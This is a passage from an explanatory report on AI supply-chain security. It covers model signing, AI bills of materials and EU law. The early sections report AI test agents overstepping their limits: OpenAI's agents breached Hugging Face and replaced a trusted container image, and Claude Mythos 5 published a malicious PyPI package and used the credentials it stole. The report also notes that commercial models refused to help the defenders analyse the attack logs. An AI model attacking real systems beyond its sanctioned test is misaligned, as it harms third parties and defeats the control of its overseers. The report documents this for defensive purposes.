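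Schneier asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also got out of its author's control. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, points out that the law applies only to someone who hacks a site knowingly. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August.

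### An ordinary weakness or a new kind of attacker

Some security specialists saw little new in the incident. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* argues that people had known since 2024 that software for processing untrusted datasets could be made to run code. (RCE is remote code execution.) Elastic, which sells security software, called the attack path "familiar" and listed existing detection rules for each step. noze mostly blames badly managed credentials.

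The record of the intrusion strongly supports this reading. Companies had problems with leaked tokens and accounts with too many rights long before language models. Elastic's point about detection is weaker, because an alert achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, and Hugging Face's tools had raised several.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* instead stressed the attacker, calling this the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack. The agents themselves discovered the weaknesses in Hugging Face's processing software, which were previously unknown. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions, spanning four and a half days. On 11 July alone there were 7,677, or one every eleven seconds on average.

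Hugging Face's own view lies between the two. Willison (2026), discussing the timeline, notes that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that the agents differed in their speed. They could try more paths and replace a failed one faster, but they also left the defenders far more evidence to read. This view fits the facts best, although nobody has measured how long a skilled human team would have needed.

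The lack of a human decision seems at least as important as the speed. A company usually estimates its risk by asking who would want to attack it and what resources they would need. Hugging Face became a target because it might have been hosting files about a test, a reason no such estimate would have included. The same repairs are needed under either reading, but they are more urgent under the second. The badly configured account had apparently existed for years, and the agents were using it within hours of getting in.

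During the same week, one of OpenAI's agents also replaced a trusted container image in an internal OpenAI store with its own image, the same kind of substitution that attackers had used against Trivy and LiteLLM. OpenAI found no sign that anything ran the replacement.

### When the defender's model refuses

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models, which noze names as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, to help read the 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because the work meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

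The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Much of that data was encoded, and a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. The company had to identify the rest before it could cancel them.

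Sophos, another security company, found this ironic because people had expected attackers to use downloadable models and defenders to use commercial ones. In this incident, the attacking agents ran on a commercial developer's models, whose refusals had been reduced for the test.

Relaxing the safeguards would also help attackers, because a model that decodes malicious code for Hugging Face will decode it for a criminal who claims to work there. Hugging Face itself said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures. One option is to verify who is asking. OpenAI has a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access, and it added Hugging Face to it after the incident. Defenders need such approval in advance if they are to use it when an attack comes at night or on a weekend.

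Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run in-house. This works for a company with plenty of computing power, but the clinic's software company might not have the hardware. Following this advice also makes the defender depend on another downloaded set of weights, which could contain a backdoor like any other.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded

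OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Among 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained access to real systems (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). In one, a software supply chain attack, Claude Mythos 5 was targeting a fictional company when it wrote a malicious Python package and published it on PyPI.

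The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

Claude did not have to break out of isolation to reach the internet. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. An honest misunderstanding is therefore more plausible than in OpenAI's incident, but in a preliminary analysis published in late August, Anthropic put part of the blame on the models and part on the test's set-up. The models may have interpreted signs of a real internet connection in a way that let them keep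 believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to take harmful actions on the real internet to pass a test.

The three-day wait that would have blocked LiteLLM's malicious versions would also have protected ordinary users here, but not the security company, whose scanner has to open new packages immediately. The scanner, like Hugging Face's workers, should have run in an environment with no credentials worth stealing.

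## Inventories and signatures across the chain

Many people who installed LiteLLM in March 2026 did not know they had it, and most people who download a model from a hub cannot tell whether it is the file its developer released. Security agencies and companies propose two controls for these problems that can apply at every stage of the supply chain. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the datasets, models and software in a product and their origins. A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since.

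### Signing a model, step by step

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format treats a model as a set of files because the settings and other files that come with the weights also affect what the model does.

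The signing program first calculates a hash of every file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash. The program puts all the hashes in a list, so one signature can cover the whole model.

The publisher then signs the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, an older signing method, the publisher keeps the number 7 secret and publishes 3 and 33. If the hash of the list is 4, the publisher calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides it by 33, and issues the remainder, 16, as the signature. A recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides it by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If the list had changed and its hash were 5, the check would fail. Real keys are so large that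 nobody can work out the secret number from the published ones.

The format accepts ordinary keys, company certificates, and Sigstore, a signing service that lets publishers sign without managing a key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity and records both in a public log. The list and signature go into a separate file, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* suggests storing next to the model.

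Before loading the model, the recipient's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature and the log entry. The recipient has to specify whose signature to expect. The uploader of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it correctly under their own name, and only a check for OpenAI's identity would have detected the fake. The program must load the same copy it checked, or an attacker could swap the files between checking and loading, as researchers did with Diffusers.

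### One changed byte, a stolen account and a signed backdoor

The SHA-256 hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Changing one byte in a multi-gigabyte file gives it a completely different hash, so the signature check fails. The check also fails after harmless changes, such as rounding a model's weights to make it smaller. Whoever makes the change has to sign the new version, and its users then have to trust that person as well as the original developer. An attacker can delete the signature, which works if the user's software accepts unsigned models.

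If an attacker takes over the publisher's account, the signature check still succeeds. This happened in the second of LiteLLM's two compromises, in October 2026, when an attacker used two engineers' stolen credentials to make the official release system build and sign a malicious package. With Sigstore, the forged signature at least appears in the public log, where the real owner can notice it if somebody is watching. The log also records when each signature was made, which helps separate versions signed before the theft from those signed after it.

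The check also succeeds if the developer signs a model that already has a backdoor. Suppose the clinic's model learned from fake letters to omit drug doses. If the developer signs the weights without knowing this, every hash still matches. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that hashes and signatures only verify that data matches its source and do not cover changes made before publication.

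It is unclear how many models are signed. HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. An earlier kind of signature, applied to changes in a model's repository, was rarely used. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%.

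### What goes into an AI bill of materials

The AIBOM grew out of the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the packages in a program. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published seven groups of fields that it recommends adding for AI. They supplement the fields for ordinary software, which the US agency CISA and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

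| Group | Number of fields | What the clinic's supplier might enter |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when, and with which tool |
| System | 9 | The assistant's components and how patient data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | The small model's version, hash and licence, and the large model it learned from |
| Datasets | 10 | The origin, content, hash and sensitivity of the web text and the specialist letters |
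| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the assistant |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certificates and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Uptime and resistance to manipulation |

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, support AIBOMs but criticise the G7's version. They argue that fields the G7 calls "not mandatory" can hardly serve as a minimum, and that some, such as security controls, are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They propose starting with a shorter list. They also point out that an AIBOM lists a system's components but cannot capture what an agent does when it connects to new tools while running.

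### Why the dataset entries are so often empty

A model is usually a fixed set of files, but a dataset may change every day, exist under several names, or be too large to hash easily. CommonPool is a table of web addresses, so its hash would stay the same even if somebody bought an expired domain and replaced the images there. A useful inventory entry would need a hash for every image.

The origin of the data is even harder to record. Friedman and Leiserson note that a company using someone else's dataset may be unable to learn its sources or how earlier owners filtered it. Even "country of origin" is unclear for text collected from all over the web. Many of the largest commercial developers disclose less than they know because they treat their training data as a trade secret, so buyers often get the least information about the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers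 to list such gaps as "known unknowns" instead of omitting the field. The clinic would then know that its supplier could not name the large model's training data.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, measured how much information is publicly available. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to generate an AIBOM from the public page of each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads.

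| Field | Share of AIBOMs that contained it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |

The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and none exceeded 68.7. These scores overstate completeness, because 20 of the 100 points are for fields that describe the AIBOM itself, such as the format name and serial number. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than a placeholder.

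Some of the gaps may come from the tool rather than the publishers. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although model pages commonly have a section on this. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear.

A complete inventory may also be false. The fake Privacy Filter copied the original's description, so a tool that reads the page would probably have scored the two about the same.

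### Accuracy and use

Recording the information during training avoids reconstructing it later. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that collects data from the training program and has a small language model write the entries. Its developers tried it on eight open-source projects and rated 59% of the 124 fields perfect and 32% good, with only minor details missing. The other 9% had large gaps or factual errors. Eight projects are too few to predict how well the tool would work on a commercial model trained by several teams.

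Inventory tools for ordinary software also make mistakes, although the task is older and simpler. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared their results with a verified set of Python projects and found poor accuracy for suppliers and licences. Some tools may miss dependencies altogether if a project lists them in a file with an unusual name.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes the limited adoption of AIBOMs to low awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping them up to date. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) found that producing SBOMs and provenance records was among the least adopted security tasks at the software organisations it studied. Interviews indicated that recipients were not yet using these documents and that companies may see them as a formality.

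### Two sets of advice

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, separates the work of making a model from the work of using one. It recommends that developers record every data source, its weight in training, and every change to the data. Two people should review changes to the model's code. Developers should also sign the finished model and the intermediate versions saved during training, because an insider could otherwise alter a saved version and restart training from it.

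The coalition wants buyers to check signatures before deployment and again while the system is running, and to refuse models without proper provenance records. Buyers should also ask suppliers for an SBOM, outside audits and evidence of who had access to the infrastructure. A small clinic probably could not demand all this, though a large bank could.

The Australian guidance, published on 16 October 2025 with agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026, is easier for a small buyer to use. It covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services in turn, with a question for the supplier about each risk, such as "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" Buyers should require an AIBOM and an SBOM or equivalent documents. Their contracts should cover security duties, and could include audit rights and limits on using the customer's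 data for training. Developers should keep outside data on an isolated system until they have tested it, store weights in formats that can't run code, and approve each model version before use.

The two differ most on poisoning. The coalition counts provenance records among the most effective defences, whereas the Australian Cyber Security Centre places more emphasis on testing and cleaning the data and warns that even a trusted source can carry some risk. The Australian position fits the evidence better where training data comes from the web, because a perfect record of the clinic's dataset would list billions of pages without showing which few hundred contained fake letters. Testing also has limits. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that detecting such material reliably is still an open research problem.

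### What the law requires in December 2026

The G7 fields, the signing format and both sets of advice are voluntary. The closest binding duties are in two EU laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and some of those duties do not apply yet.

| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: document the model, inform companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data | Developers of general-purpose AI models | In effect since 2 August 2025 |
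| AI Act: detailed technical documentation, including the origin of data | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU | In effect since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: draw up an SBOM | The same manufacturers | Starts on 11 December 2027 |

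The European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties in that row, unless the Act classes the model as a systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary.

An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply first to listed uses such as recruitment, and later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Friedman and Leiserson point out that the Act requires much of the information in an AIBOM, but not an AIBOM itself. The law firm Morgan Lewis therefore suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum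 Elements* (2026) that the voluntary G7 fields could help companies comply.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM, but the SBOM only has to cover a product's top-level dependencies, the packages the manufacturer chose directly. LiteLLM reached some users through another package that depended on it, so an SBOM that met only this minimum might have omitted LiteLLM. Manufacturers must show the SBOM to the authorities on request but do not have to publish it. The Act also excludes most medical devices and non-commercial open-source software, and it generally does not cover software that customers only use through a website. The clinic, which received a web address and a password, might therefore get no SBOM even after December 2027.

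### What provenance can and cannot establish

Provenance can help detect extrinsic tampering only when the tampering happens after the record begins, and it can't show that a component is free of intrinsic flaws. In the first LiteLLM compromise, in March, the attackers bypassed the official build system and uploaded their own file, so a check that the package came from that system would have exposed it. The October package would have passed the same check. Fake letters on the web are also an extrinsic threat, but they enter the data before anyone signs anything.

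An inventory can reveal flaws that somebody has already found. A company that sees an old version of NVIDIA's NeMo on its list can look up the loading flaw and install the fix. If a list names CommonPool, the buyer can learn from an audit of that dataset that it contained passports and CVs. But a list with no known problems may only mean that nobody has looked. A valid signature doesn't rule out problems either, because a model that memorised a patient's telephone number can be signed like any other.

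Supporters reply that these controls are most useful after a problem is found. Friedman and Leiserson argue that an inventory lets a company assess a newly discovered risk quickly, and the coalition warns that incidents take longer to resolve without provenance records. If researchers discovered the fake letters, the data company could identify the affected dataset, the developer could find the models trained on it, and the software company could warn the clinic that day. Without records, each company would first have to work out whether it was affected. The benefit depends on every company in the chain keeping its list current and searching it, and the adoption study suggests that few do.

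The records also help assign responsibility. The clinic can complain only to the software company, but that company could use a signed model and its AIBOM to show which developer supplied the weights and what that developer had disclosed about the data. That would help settle who should pay for the repair. But after an account theft, the signature identifies the account's owner, so investigators need other evidence to find the thief.
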